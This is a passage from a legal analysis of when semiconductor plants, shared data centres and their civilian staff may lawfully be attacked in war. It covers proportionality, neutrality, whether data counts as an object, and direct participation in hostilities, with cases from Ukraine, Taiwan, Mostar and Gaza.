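The regional governor, Alexander Bogomaz, reported six people killed and 42 injured and called the strike an "inhumane act" of terror, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026). Tsybulska gives an official toll of seven dead. Some Russian war bloggers were instead bewildered that such a crucial supplier was still operating within range of Ukrainian missiles after four years of war, Bryanski (2026) reported for Reuters in *Putin questions crucial infrastructure protection amid intensified Ukrainian attacks*. Three days after the strike, the Kremlin said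 that President Putin had discussed protecting critical infrastructure with his Security Council.

The bloggers' complaint assumed that the plant mattered to the troops. Because the bloggers had no reason to help Ukraine's legal case, their complaint is better evidence of the plant's role than anything Kyiv said. It also suggests that Russia did little to meet its duty to keep civilians away from a likely target.

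Ukraine could also point to a definite military advantage. RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's General Staff, the plant had stopped working and the supply of missile chips could be interrupted for six months. That estimate comes from the attacker and was made after the strike, while the legal test is what Ukraine could reasonably have expected beforehand. But Kremniy El was one of a handful of Russian plants of its kind, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Six earlier drone attacks had failed to do critical damage, so Ukraine also had a good reason to use a heavier weapon that explodes inside the building.

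The seven deaths and dozens of injuries still count, but few lawyers would call them excessive, because the plant was a leading source of missile electronics and Russia was firing such missiles at Ukrainian cities. The judgement might have been different if the plant had been a minor supplier, or if Ukraine had expected to kill several hundred people on a full shift.

The General Staff called the strike part of an effort to reduce Russia's "military-economic potential". That phrase would cover a tractor factory, and it is much closer to total-war doctrine than to the Protocol. Ukraine did not need that justification here, and President Zelensky gave a better one when he described Kremniy El as one of Russia's important military factories (Reuters, 2026).

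In October Ukraine reportedly used the same kind of missile on the Proton plant in Oryol. *Russian plant supplying components for Iskander missiles reportedly struck* (Murdoch, 2026) describes Proton as a maker of electronic components for several Russian weapons. If this is right, the legal case is much the same.

### Plants with civilian customers

On 22 June 2026 Ukrainian cruise missiles hit the Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant, which seems to have had a wider range of customers. Its website describes it as one of Russia's largest silicon foundries, specialising in making and exporting microelectronics and power electronics, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026). Ukraine's military said Russia used the plant's products directly in precision-guided weapons. *Ukraine Hits Voronezh Plant Producing Electronics for Iskander,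 Kh-101 Missile Systems* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) also lists onboard computers and air-defence equipment among the uses.

The attack killed at least five people, wounded dozens and damaged several residential buildings. The regional governor said that most of the plant's employees had reached a shelter in time and were unharmed, despite severe damage to the building.

Civilian sales do not protect a chip plant that also fills military orders. The study group thought it did not matter whether military use exceeds half of the total, and Schmitt takes the same view of a power station that mostly supplies households. But the attacker must establish that the military orders are real and which building fulfils them.

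Under the prevailing view, military use of any part of a building makes the whole building a target. A minority of the study group, including Schmitt, holds that if the attacker can identify the part in military use and hit it separately, only that part may be attacked. This dispute has little practical effect for chip factories. A speck of dust in a fab's clean room can ruin a batch of chips, and Tsybulska cites a Radio Liberty report that a serious shock to the building is enough to stop production. An attack on the military production line would therefore almost certainly stop the civilian one too.

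The study group preferred the view that damage to the civilian side of the plant counts as civilian harm in the proportionality assessment. The deaths of workers and neighbours also count, and a fab puts them at added risk because it stores toxic and flammable gases such as arsine and silane. Lost profits and delayed deliveries do not count in themselves.

If an arms maker buys only one batch a year from a plant that mostly makes chips for washing machines, the plant's contribution to military action is probably too small to count as effective. Much depends on whether the arms maker could buy the batch elsewhere. Russia has few domestic alternatives, and sanctions make it hard to buy foreign equipment. Losing a modest plant may therefore hurt Russia's army more than losing a much larger one would hurt an army with many suppliers.

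### TSMC

TSMC's leading-edge plants in Taiwan are much harder to judge. Their chips go mostly to commercial buyers, but the company's products also end up in weapons. According to Fortune (2023), TSMC components are used in Apple's iPhones, Nvidia's AI servers and F-35 fighter jets.

A plant can be a military target only if it contributes to the military action of a party to the war, so its status depends on who is fighting. If China attacked Taiwan and the United States stayed out, chips in American fighters and data centres would be irrelevant. China would need evidence that a particular plant was supplying Taiwan's own forces. Taiwan's missiles, like Russia's, can probably use older kinds of chip, so a leading-edge plant making phone and AI processors would probably remain a civilian object.

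If American forces joined the war, China would have a better argument for attacking TSMC's plants. The Pentagon rents computing power from companies that buy AI chips in huge numbers, and TSMC makes nearly all of the important ones. Some of the chips it makes this month will almost certainly be used for military work one day. The plants are also few and well known. China could therefore claim to know that the enemy would use the chips and which buildings they came from, which is more than Iran knew about Amazon's data centres.

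The argument is weaker on how much difference a plant makes to military capacity. AI chips took up only a small part of advanced chip production in 2025, and the American armed forces probably use a small share of their computing power. If the armed forces ran short, the government could draw on chips already in American data centres, because American law lets it put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. The loss of new chips would affect phone buyers and AI companies first and the armed forces last, so it is hard to say that destroying a plant offers a definite military advantage.

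An older, less famous plant might be a more plausible target. If China were at war with the United States and learned which plant made parts for the F-35, it would have a stronger case for attacking that plant than for attacking the one making Nvidia's best processors.

Some Americans have proposed destroying Taiwan's chip plants if China invades. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, compared this to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered in 1940, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The comparison is poor because warships are military by nature and chip factories are not. Before bombing a plant that China had seized, American forces would need evidence of how China planned to use it. Taiwan's National Security Bureau thinks China could do little with a captured plant, because leading-edge work could not continue without ultra-pure materials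 and equipment from foreign companies such as ASML, Applied Materials and KLA, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. If the bureau is right, bombing the plant would deny China little. China might run older production lines for a while to make military chips, but an attacker could then justify striking only the buildings that housed those lines.

Taiwan's status is disputed, and *Taiwan Statehood (or not) and its Ramification for Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024) discusses whether it is a state. If it is not, a war between only China and Taiwan might legally be an internal conflict, to which Additional Protocol I would not apply as a treaty. This would make little difference to the plants, because the definition of a military objective is customary law in both internal and international conflicts.

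### From wafer to weapon

An attacker would also have to consider how long the loss of a plant would take to affect the enemy's forces. If a leading-edge fab stops, deliveries of finished AI chips fall about four months later. Manufacturers still have to build the chips into servers, and a cloud company has to install and test them, which takes weeks if the data centre is ready and longer if it is not. Military users then have to train or adapt their software and get it approved. Six months from wafer to military use would probably be quick, and a year would not be surprising.

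The law does not specify how soon a military advantage must arrive. The Red Cross's commentary says that attackers should disregard advantages that "would only appear in the long term". That passage concerns the proportionality rule, which refers to a "concrete and direct" advantage, but the study group found no well-founded reason to treat the "definite" advantage required for choosing a target differently on this point. It also recorded the opposing view that choosing a target requires less certainty than justifying civilian deaths. On that view, a distant gain might be enough to justify attacking an empty plant but not one full of workers.

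Under a footnote to the International Criminal Court's list of war-crime elements, however, the military advantage need not be close to the attack in time or place, as long as the attacker could foresee it. The footnote's supporters had in mind operations such as the feints that drew German forces away from Normandy in 1944, whose benefits came later and elsewhere. Delay therefore does not rule out an attack on a factory, but the attacker must also predict that the war will still be going on when the shortage arrives, that the enemy will not have found another supplier, and that the shortage will reach the enemy's forces.

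In a short war, predictions that a chip shortage will bring a military advantage usually fail. A government that expects to win in six weeks cannot claim one from a shortage that begins in six months. If China planned to take Taiwan quickly, it would have no military reason to destroy a leading-edge fab, because the strike would help only if the plan failed.

Ukraine's position in March 2026 was very different. The war had lasted four years, and nobody could sensibly have counted on its ending by the autumn. Russia also loses a set of chips with every missile it fires and has to make more. It had stockpiles, so Tsybulska expected the shortage to build gradually, but it would still reach the front if the war continued.

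AI chips are not used up in this way. They run for years, so destroying the fab that made them only stops the enemy's stock from growing. That could matter a good deal in a long war. If a country's stock of AI chips would otherwise have doubled every year, a two-year halt would leave it with a quarter of what it had expected. But its armed forces might still have all the chips they needed, and the attacker would have to show that they did not.

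A long war also tends to produce better evidence of whether a factory serves the military. If the government ordered a foundry to make guidance chips before anything else, as Britain's Ministry of Munitions directed shell production in 1915, the foundry would clearly be working for the army. Total mobilisation can therefore turn more factories into lawful targets, but only because of what the government has made them do.

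### Suppliers in countries not at war

When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, American forces were renting computing power from companies that depend on chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. Taiwan was not fighting anyone, so Iran would have had no right to bomb its chip factories, however much they helped the American war effort.

Under the UN Charter, a state may not use force against another state without its consent unless the Security Council authorises it or the state is defending itself against an armed attack. Selling goods to the enemy is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to rebels was not one. The definition of a military objective limits what a state may hit in a war, so it does not permit a state to start one with a supplier state.

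The older law of neutrality is also fairly lenient towards private firms. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral government must not supply war material itself, but it need not stop its companies from exporting arms, or anything else useful to an army, to either side. A country at war may stop ships carrying such goods to its enemy, though this does little to stop chips, which are light and usually travel by air.

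A neutral government can also choose to restrict its firms. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported that Taiwan had put the Voronezh plant on its sanctions list before Ukraine hit it. Under the 1907 rules, neutrals were supposed to apply such bans equally to both sides. Many governments now think neutrals are allowed to favour the victim of aggression, but Russia disagrees.

On 15 April 2026 Russia's defence ministry published the names of 11 European branches of Ukrainian companies that it said were making strike drones. A second list named ten foreign makers of components, some of them in Madrid, Venice and Haifa, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry publishes list of European drone manufacturers* (2026). The lists also included the Netherlands, according to European Pravda's *Russia threatens European firms producing drones for Ukraine* (2026). Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of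 Russia's Security Council, called the publication "a register of potential legitimate targets", as quoted in Euronews' *Potential targets*.

According to TASS (2026), Russia's state news agency, the ministry argued that European governments were turning their countries into Ukraine's "strategic support base" through a "creeping transformation". In August an adviser to Putin said that "unknown sources" might attack British factories (Langford, 2026, *Putin adviser raises attacks on British drone factories*). An attack that Russia secretly organised would be no more lawful than an open one.

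The support-base argument fails against a country that only makes and sells components. If it succeeded, any government could widen a war to every country that traded with its enemy, and the supply chain for AI chips would draw in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The argument would be stronger against a country that let the enemy launch attacks from its territory.

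If Russia bombed a drone parts factory in Germany, it would commit an unlawful use of force and start an armed conflict with Germany. The law of armed conflict would then apply to the strike, and the factory might well be a military objective. Russia would also need to hit the right building, and one of Meduza's readers raised doubts about a Munich address on the first list.

The Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits onto TSMC's wafers, is even further from the fighting. In a war over Taiwan, it would be protected as long as the Netherlands was at peace with China. If the Netherlands joined the war, China would still struggle to justify bombing ASML's factory, because a new machine takes months to build and install before it makes a single chip. ASML's spare parts and repair crews might affect chip production sooner, since a fab's existing machines need regular maintenance.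 To justify attacking them, China would have to show that the fab they kept running was itself a military objective.

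## How a shared data centre differs from a munitions plant

A data centre differs from a munitions plant in ways that greatly affect how many civilians an attack would harm, although the total-war argument treats it as a modern version of one. Yandex built its Sasovo data centre in a converted corner of a machine-tool plant, according to Nhamo (2026), in *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road*, an opinion article for The Zimbabwean. The site burned in October, and Nhamo thought it still unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at the servers or at the factory around them. Armies need machine tools to make weapons, so a bomber planner in 1943 would have recognised the factory as a target at once, and a lawyer today could ask what it makes and who buys it. Neither would learn much about the server hall's military use by looking at it.

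### Shells and server time

A shell factory makes shells, which almost nobody but an army wants. A data centre takes in electricity and network traffic and gives off heat. A thermal camera can show roughly how hard the machines are working, but not whether they are running an air force's targeting software or a film-streaming service, because both produce the same heat.

Military and civilian customers often share a single machine. Cloud companies use software called a hypervisor to divide one physical server into several virtual machines, which they can rent to different customers. Storage systems split files into pieces and spread them over many disks to protect against disk failure. A defence ministry's files may share a disk with a private company's, and neither customer knows which disk it is. Cloud companies also sell dedicated machines and closed regions for government work, and armies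 probably use them for their most sensitive tasks. But if an army rents ordinary capacity, the building has no separate military section for an attacker to target.

Cloud software also moves the work, sometimes within minutes, to balance the load or avoid a fault. A drone cruising at 180 kilometres an hour needs more than three hours to fly 600 kilometres, so the military job that justified the launch may have finished before the drone arrives. An attacker with good evidence that an army uses the site every night can still justify a strike by expected future use, but one intercepted connection is very weak evidence of regular use.

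An army can fire stockpiled shells for months after the factory has burned down, but it can't stockpile computing. If it depends on a data centre and has no substitute, it is affected as soon as it loses the site. This difference helps the attacker, because the military advantage is easier to foresee than it is with a chip factory.

Armies can usually afford to keep copies of their systems in other regions, while a dental practice or a corner shop often has no copies and cannot easily hire engineers to move its systems during a war. When a shared data centre burns, the least prepared customers are therefore likely to lose most, and most of them will be civilians, whereas a fire at a munitions plant hurts the army.

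### Two ways to count the civilian share

Most lawyers treat a partly military building as a single target, but they disagree about how much its civilian contents should count. The disagreement intensified after Israel destroyed the Al-Jalaa tower in Gaza on 15 May 2021. The 12-storey block contained flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, and Israel said that Hamas was using several floors. Israel gave an hour's warning and the occupants left before the strike, so the legal dispute was mostly about the value of the lost flats and offices.

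Israel holds that the rest of the tower did not count in the proportionality assessment, because Hamas's use of part of the building had made all of it a military objective. The United States interprets the law the same way. Michael Schmitt explains the reasoning in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021). The proportionality rule covers harm only to civilians and civilian objects, and a building that is a military objective cannot also be a civilian object. Denmark's military manual takes the same position, at least for objects that an attacker cannot divide.

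The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that the whole building is a military objective, but holds that the attacker must still weigh the effect on its civilian parts, such as flats above a munitions store. The attacker must also weigh the effect on civilian use of things the military and civilians share, such as a bridge or a power station. Otherwise, the ICRC argues, "a fairly minor military use" would make the rest of the building irrelevant, however important it was.

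Schmitt thinks the ICRC's view conflicts with the treaty's wording and could encourage armies to move into large civilian buildings, because having more civilian property around them makes them harder to attack lawfully. He also concedes that the American view can permit attacks that hurt civilians far more than the military need justifies. Some governments apply it with limits. Israeli military lawyers told him that their forces try to spare the parts of a building the enemy is not using, and Denmark tells its forces to count the civilian share when it is of "particular and direct importance" to protected people. But these limits are policies, which a government can drop in a hard war. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in the Yale Law Journal that attacks on dual-use objects over several decades have made the distinction that protects civilians less clear, and that the United States played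 a critical part in this.

### A site with 5 per cent military load

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers. An army runs its operational planning on 500 of them, banks use 3,000, a hospital network uses 500, and shops, broadcasters and games companies use the other 6,000. The attacker somehow knows all this, and expects a missile to start a fire that destroys everything. On both views the site is a military objective if it passes the usual two-part test, despite the small military share. The views then differ on what the attacker must weigh against that advantage:

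| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians and neighbours killed or injured | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who die or fall ill because the hospital network fails | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| The 9,500 servers doing civilian work | Does not count | Counts |
| Bank customers unable to pay for a week | Counts only if it leads to physical harm | The lost civilian use counts, but mere inconvenience does not |

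Harm to patients who rely on the hospital network counts under both views, because patients are not part of the building. Without that network, an attacker who followed the American and Israeli view would have little to weigh except the danger to a few technicians and neighbours, which a night attack after a warning could reduce almost to zero. Under that view, the attacker could then destroy nineteen civilian servers for every military one without breaching the proportionality rule.

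On the ICRC's view, the lawfulness of the strike would depend on what the army stood to lose. If it had a copy elsewhere and could resume planning within the hour, the destruction would very probably be excessive. If those 500 machines held its only advanced AI chips, and the attacker was trying to stop an offensive that week, the strike might be lawful even counting the harm to the banks. Reasonable commanders could disagree about cases in between.

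According to Just Security, an attacker who follows the ICRC's view must also consider whether a cyber operation could cut off the army's access, or whether a strike could hit only the part of the building that holds the military servers. If either would work, the attacker must use it. In this example, the danger to patients would require the same care under the American view.

Israel counts damage to civilian property inside a building, such as furniture. Many data centres rent floor space to companies that install their own servers, and a bank's rack on a rented floor seems similar to furniture in this respect. According to Just Security, however, the servers are probably part of the military objective because they are fixed to the building and networked together. In a building full of rented racks, that classification could determine whether damage to several thousand machines counts.

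Schmitt holds the minority view that an attacker who can hit the military part of a target alone may not attack the rest. This matters little for chip factories but could matter a great deal for data centres, because a missile can seldom pick out the army's work, while a hacker inside the army's account may be able to. On Schmitt's reading, a state with good enough hackers could therefore lose the right to bomb the building. Critics object that this would restrict advanced armed forces more than crude ones. Schmitt replies that attackers with better weapons already have stricter legal duties.

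The American view fits the treaty's wording better. The choice between the views rarely matters for a munitions plant, because so little of it is civilian, but nearly all of a shared data centre may be civilian. The smaller the army's share, the more civilian property the American view leaves uncounted, which is a strong reason to prefer the ICRC's view.

### The bridge at Mostar

Courts have had few chances to decide how to weigh the civilian use of a military objective. The closest precedent concerns the Old Bridge at Mostar in Bosnia. On 8 November 1993, a tank of the Croatian Defence Council (HVO), the Bosnian Croat army, fired on the bridge all day. The mainly Muslim Bosnian army was using it to move troops, food and equipment, and civilians on the right bank also depended on it for food and medicine.

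In 2013 the trial judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the Old Bridge in Mostar was a military target, but that the effect of its destruction on Muslim civilians was disproportionate to the expected military advantage. They cited the enclave's isolation and the psychological effect of losing a famous landmark (main passages in Tribess, *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al*, ICRC casebook). They also noted that the HVO, the Bosnian Croat force, destroyed the nearby Kamenica bridge a few days later, which ended all access across the river in the town. The harm to civilians therefore depended on whether another crossing survived, much as the harm to a bank from losing one data centre depends on whether its second still works.

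In 2017 the appeal judges overturned the finding that destroying the bridge was a crime. The charge was wanton destruction not justified by military necessity. The judges reasoned that destroying a military target, which by definition offers a definite military advantage, could not in itself be wanton, and the trial judges had not found that the attack destroyed any other property. The appeal judges did not rule that the harm to civilians was irrelevant. Judge Fausto Pocar, the only dissenter, thought they had confused two tests, since a disproportionate attack is unlawful even against a military target and so cannot be a military necessity. Jean-Claude Antonetti, the presiding trial judge, had taken the opposite view, writing that if the bridge was a military objective it simply had to be destroyed, and that there is no such thing as proportionate destruction.

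The ICRC cites the trial judgment to support its view on shared buildings. Schmitt thinks this is a mistake, because the whole bridge served a military purpose and the judges never had to separate a civilian part from a military one. On his reading, they rightly counted the hunger and illness that would follow from cutting off the enclave, which count on every view. Mostar is therefore a better guide to the hospital in the example than to the banks' servers. It is a weak precedent in any case, because the appeal removed the conviction. *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?* also criticises the trial judges for never explaining how they weighed the bridge's military value against the damage to the population.

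### Warrants over Ukraine's power grid

In 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for three senior Russian officers and former defence minister Sergei Shoigu over Russia's attacks on Ukraine's electricity system in the winter of 2022–23, when Shoigu was in office. The warrants allege that the men directed attacks at civilian objects and caused excessive incidental harm to civilians. The judges thought that some of the installations might have been military objectives, but that the expected civilian harm from attacking those was clearly excessive.

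That reasoning suits data centres because it does not require proving the status of every building. A prosecutor could argue that most sites hit in a campaign were civilian, and that the harm from hitting the others was far too great. But a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, and the court has not tried any of the four. Losing power for weeks in sub-zero weather also endangers people much more directly than losing a payment app.

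In Articles of War's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026), Mark Lattimer, who runs the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, warns that a commander who skips the proportionality assessment because a site is "dual-use" may face the more serious accusation of aiming at civilians. The ICC has held that an attack on civilians can be a crime even if it also had a legitimate military target. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that some apparently disproportionate attacks may justify an inference that civilians were the real target. Lattimer argues that secrecy may protect a commander after one strike but is a weaker defence after a long series of them.

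### Harm at a distance

Under both views, an attacker must count indirect harm, but only death, injury and physical damage clearly qualify. Just Security notes that lawyers agree inconvenience does not count, but have not settled whether the loss of a system's function can count by itself. An attacker could therefore ignore the trouble people in Dubai had reaching their bank accounts, unless it lasted long enough to cause something like severe hunger. The digital rights group SMEX warns that if a hospital loses its patient records, staff could make mistakes with medicines or miss operations, with potentially fatal results, and an attacker would have to count that risk.

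The harm must also be foreseeable and not too remote. Secrecy about who uses a data centre could therefore help the attacker, who can hardly foresee the effect on a hospital not known to be a customer. Just Security accepts that such effects are hard to predict, because operators seldom reveal what they host.

Ignorance of a data centre's civilian users soon becomes a weaker excuse for attacking it. Cloud companies advertise their large customers, and earlier breakdowns show which services fail when a site does. A first strike also reveals a lot. After Sasovo shut down on 8 October, anyone could read which Russian services had stopped, so whoever ordered the strike on Vladimir three days later had much better information about the likely effects on civilians. Iran, too, had a month of news about the Gulf outages before it reportedly hit Amazon's site in Bahrain again on 1 April.

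UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that an attacker must assess the military advantage of destroying a data centre without regard to any backups. Just Security does take backups into account and concludes that they reduce the advantage. Ignoring them would make almost any strike on a military site look valuable. An attacker might ignore the army's backups but assume that the banks' backups would work, and so count very little civilian harm. This inconsistency would distort the assessment. An honest attacker would estimate how well each customer could recover, and would usually find that the army was better prepared.

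### Whether data is an object

When an attack destroys a server, its owner loses a machine worth thousands of dollars and perhaps files worth far more. The law of armed conflict clearly protects the machine if it is civilian. Whether it protects the files depends on whether data counts as an "object", because the rules on civilian property refer only to objects.

The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of the law of cyber warfare, reports that most of its international experts did not consider data an object. They relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which describes an object as something visible and tangible, and data is neither. A minority disagreed because, on the majority's view, an army could delete valuable civilian records without breaking the rules that protect civilian objects.

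In *Military Objectives 2.0*, Mačák (2015) argued that the majority had misread the commentary, which predates the World Wide Web and mentions computers only twice. The commentary called objects visible and tangible to distinguish them from aims, such as victory, so that nobody could justify an attack as a strike on the enemy's goals. On Mačák's reading, data counts as an object because an attacker can alter or destroy it.

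The historical point is persuasive, and it removes the majority's main authority, but it does not prove that states regard data as an object. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a UNIDIR study published in July (Biggio and Kastelic 2026), found that only 11 states have a public position. Seven, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany, treat data as an object. Israel and Denmark do not, though both accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. The other two want further study.

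Biggio and Kastelic imagine two data centres on the same power grid, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. Malware then hits the grid. If it starts fires, everyone agrees that this is an attack, but only states that treat data as an object would count the lost records as civilian harm. If it only wipes the records, states that take the restrictive view would not call it an attack, so the proportionality rule would not apply and only a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians would remain.

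Whether data counts as an object matters most in a missile strike when no other copy of the data exists. In September 2025, a lithium-ion battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed a storage system that held civil servants' working files and had no outside backup. If a missile had done the same, an attacker who did not think data was an object would have counted the burnt equipment but not the loss of years of public records.

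Treating data as an object could also make military files military objectives. UNIDIR points out that an army might then claim the right to destroy part of the building that holds them. But an attacker who could delete the files remotely might have to do that instead of striking the building, because the law requires attackers to choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage.

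### Batteries, diesel and smoke

A data centre cannot explode as the Silvertown munitions works in east London did in January 1917, killing 73 people, but its batteries and diesel can burn. The batteries keep the servers running for the first minutes of a power cut, until diesel generators take over. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 40-megawatt site with fuel for two days would store nearly half a million litres. Burning lithium-ion batteries can give off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, and the water that firefighters use may carry pollutants into drains and soil.

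Researchers know little about which pollutants the 2026 attacks on data centres released. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October. It notes that data centres often stand in populated areas, and that reports have focused on lost services, with little coverage of pollution.

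Additional Protocol I bans attacks expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment, and a fire at one data centre would almost certainly fall short of that. The ordinary proportionality rule matters more. If an attacker can foresee that smoke will injure people in the flats next door, those injuries count under every view of proportionality. Satellite images may not reveal who a data centre's customers are, but they can show its generators and fuel tanks, which usually stand outdoors, so an attacker would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the risk.

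### Protected status for data centres

Some people conclude that the ordinary rules don't protect shared data centres well enough. SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets under international humanitarian law at all. Its director, Mohamad Najem, calls a strike on one an attack on civic life and compares data centres to the electric grid and sewage systems.

Comparing data centres to the power grid does not help SMEX's argument much, because states have bombed power stations for decades and many lawyers regard them as typical military objectives. The law specially protects a short list of things, including hospitals, cultural property, drinking-water works, dams and nuclear power stations, and even those can lose protection through certain kinds of military use. Waterworks are on the list because people die without water. As hospitals and emergency services move their systems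 into data centres, some data centres may become equally vital, but one that mainly serves games companies is not vital in this way.

SMEX also urges governments and operators to take precautions so that data centres "do not become lawful targets", and calls for a firewall between military and civilian use. This implies that data centres can already become lawful targets. SMEX also accepts that destroying them may not always harm civilians more than it benefits the attacker. Its position is best read as a proposal to change both the law and industry practice.

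The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) sets out six digital threats to civilians in current wars. The ICRC has also asked states to take practical measures to protect civilian digital infrastructure, including data centres that military operations may endanger, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

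Since 2020 the ICRC has also been working on a digital emblem, an equivalent of the red cross painted on a hospital roof to show pilots that the building is protected. The emblem would be a signed marker attached to the servers or network addresses of medical services and Red Cross organisations, and a hacker's software could check for it before going further. An international conference of states and Red Cross societies encouraged the work in October 2024.

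The emblem would only mark systems that the law already protects, so it would not give data centres a new status. A drone could not read it, but it might still help indirectly. If an attacker's own scan found a hospital's marker on machines in a shared building, the attacker could no longer say that harm to patients was unforeseeable. However, the emblem would also identify hospitals' systems to attackers who do not care about the law, and a dishonest army could put it on its own servers.

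The main objection to any special status is that armies would exploit it. Schmitt's worry about counting the civilian parts of a building applies far more strongly to a complete ban on attacks. If nobody could lawfully strike a commercial data centre, it would be the safest place in the country for targeting software, and an enemy losing soldiers to that software would soon stop respecting the ban. The civilian customers would then lose both the ban's protection and the caution that the ordinary rules require.

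A hospital that shelters fighters or stores weapons for them can lose its legal protection, but usually only after a warning and a reasonable time to stop. Under a similar rule for data centres, an army that received a warning could move its software to another building within minutes, so the attacker would gain little from the first warning. Still, the civilians in the first building would be safe, and an army that had to keep moving might find it easier to use its own servers.

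States could instead protect only those sites that agree to take no military work. An operator would list the buildings, refuse to run anything for armed forces in them, and let a neutral inspector check. Inspection would be difficult because customers encrypt their work and an officer can open an ordinary account under a private name. But an army could not openly place contracts in those buildings, and a site caught doing military work would be removed from the list. The scheme would not protect customers in buildings that still took both civilian and military work, and no group of states has adopted such a scheme.

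## The civilian staff of data centres and chip factories

An attack on a data centre or a chip factory can be lawful even if everyone inside is a civilian. The 1977 Protocol rejected Spaight's claim that arms workers are warriors, but states never defined the "direct part in hostilities" for which civilians lose their protection. The remaining dispute over the total-war claim about workers is mostly about what that phrase means. Its meaning matters more for the staff of technology companies than it did for Krupp's fitters, because some technology employees do work much closer to the fighting than making guns.

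Four workers show the range:

- A technician replaces failed servers in a data centre that an army uses.
- An engineer keeps the machines running in a chip factory with some military orders.
- A cloud engineer tunes a targeting system for a military client.
- A company employee breaks into enemy military networks on a government's behalf.

### Direct participation in hostilities

The ICRC spent five years discussing the phrase with legal and military experts, including Michael Schmitt. They could not agree on several points, so in 2009 the ICRC published its own guidance. It does not bind states, but most lawyers start from its three criteria, and an act must meet all of them:

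- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm "in one causal step", or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the design of the act is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

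The requirement of direct causation excludes most workers, because people who only build up or maintain an army's ability to do harm contribute to the harm indirectly. The ICRC counts weapons research, arms production and the supply of electricity and fuel as indirect contributions. It rejected wider tests, such as "materially facilitating harm", because they would cover the whole war effort and expose much of the population to attack.

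A contribution can be indispensable without being direct. An army cannot fight without ammunition, but the people who make it are not direct participants. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the other lookouts could have managed alone. Distance does not matter much, since a drone pilot on another continent takes a direct part and a cook at the front does not.

A server technician maintains an army's capacity, much as a power-station worker does, and so remains a civilian. That might change if the work directly supports fighting. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port is not taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who delivers it to guns that are firing almost certainly is. A technician who keeps a drone unit's servers running at the front during an attack is in much the same position as the second driver.

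Workers in an ammunition factory make something soldiers can use at once, yet the ICRC's experts generally agreed that they do not take a direct part in hostilities. The chip engineer is further from the fighting, because somebody still has to build the chip into a weapon and fire it. The experts disagreed about people who assemble home-made bombs, which insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan often did close to where they planted them. Schmitt recalls in *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) that the experts with military experience firmly rejected the ICRC's view that an attacker could not target the assemblers away from their workshops. The closest case involving chips would be a workshop just behind the front that fits them into drones for that night's flights.

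The cyber operator is the clearest participant of the four. The ICRC includes attacks on military computer networks, and spying through them, among the acts that can do enough harm for direct participation. Working from an office in another country makes no difference. An employee who shuts down an air-defence network loses protection while doing so, but one who disrupts an online shop's payments does not take a direct part if nobody suffers physical harm and no military operation is affected. Keeping intruders out of a company's own commercial systems is not direct participation either, because it is meant to protect the company, not to harm the enemy's forces.

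### The engineer and the targeting system

Tuning a targeting system can clearly do enough harm to meet the harm threshold for direct participation in hostilities, and an engineer who knows what the system is for can hardly deny that the work supports one side. It is harder to show that the work causes the harm directly. The ICRC treats identifying targets and passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as direct participation but treats design as indirect, and tuning software resembles both.

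Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) discusses the American software company Palantir, whose Maven system analyses military data to find targets. Unnamed sources told American newspapers and broadcasters that the armed forces used Palantir's systems to identify potential targets in Iran. The company often places its own engineers with clients to set up the software. Keskin Kalyon concludes that engineers who operate these systems for the campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part in hostilities, while staff who work on general infrastructure or in human resources are not.

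Palantir says that Maven "does not make lethal decisions" and that people still choose the targets. That is a weak defence for the engineers, because a scout who radios in an enemy position is certainly a participant, even though a commander makes the decision.

Keskin Kalyon's other step is more doubtful. The ICRC's test requires a specific operation, and Keskin Kalyon would treat the whole American targeting campaign as one, even if the engineer does not know which strikes will follow. The argument relies on an example from Nils Melzer, the lawyer who wrote the ICRC guidance, of a trainer who prepares people for a planned attack without knowing its date. But a campaign against thousands of targets is much less specific than one planned attack. The ICRC also accepts that producing weapons can be direct participation when it is an integral part of a specific operation. If a whole campaign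 counts as one operation, a worker making shells for it would seem to be a participant too.

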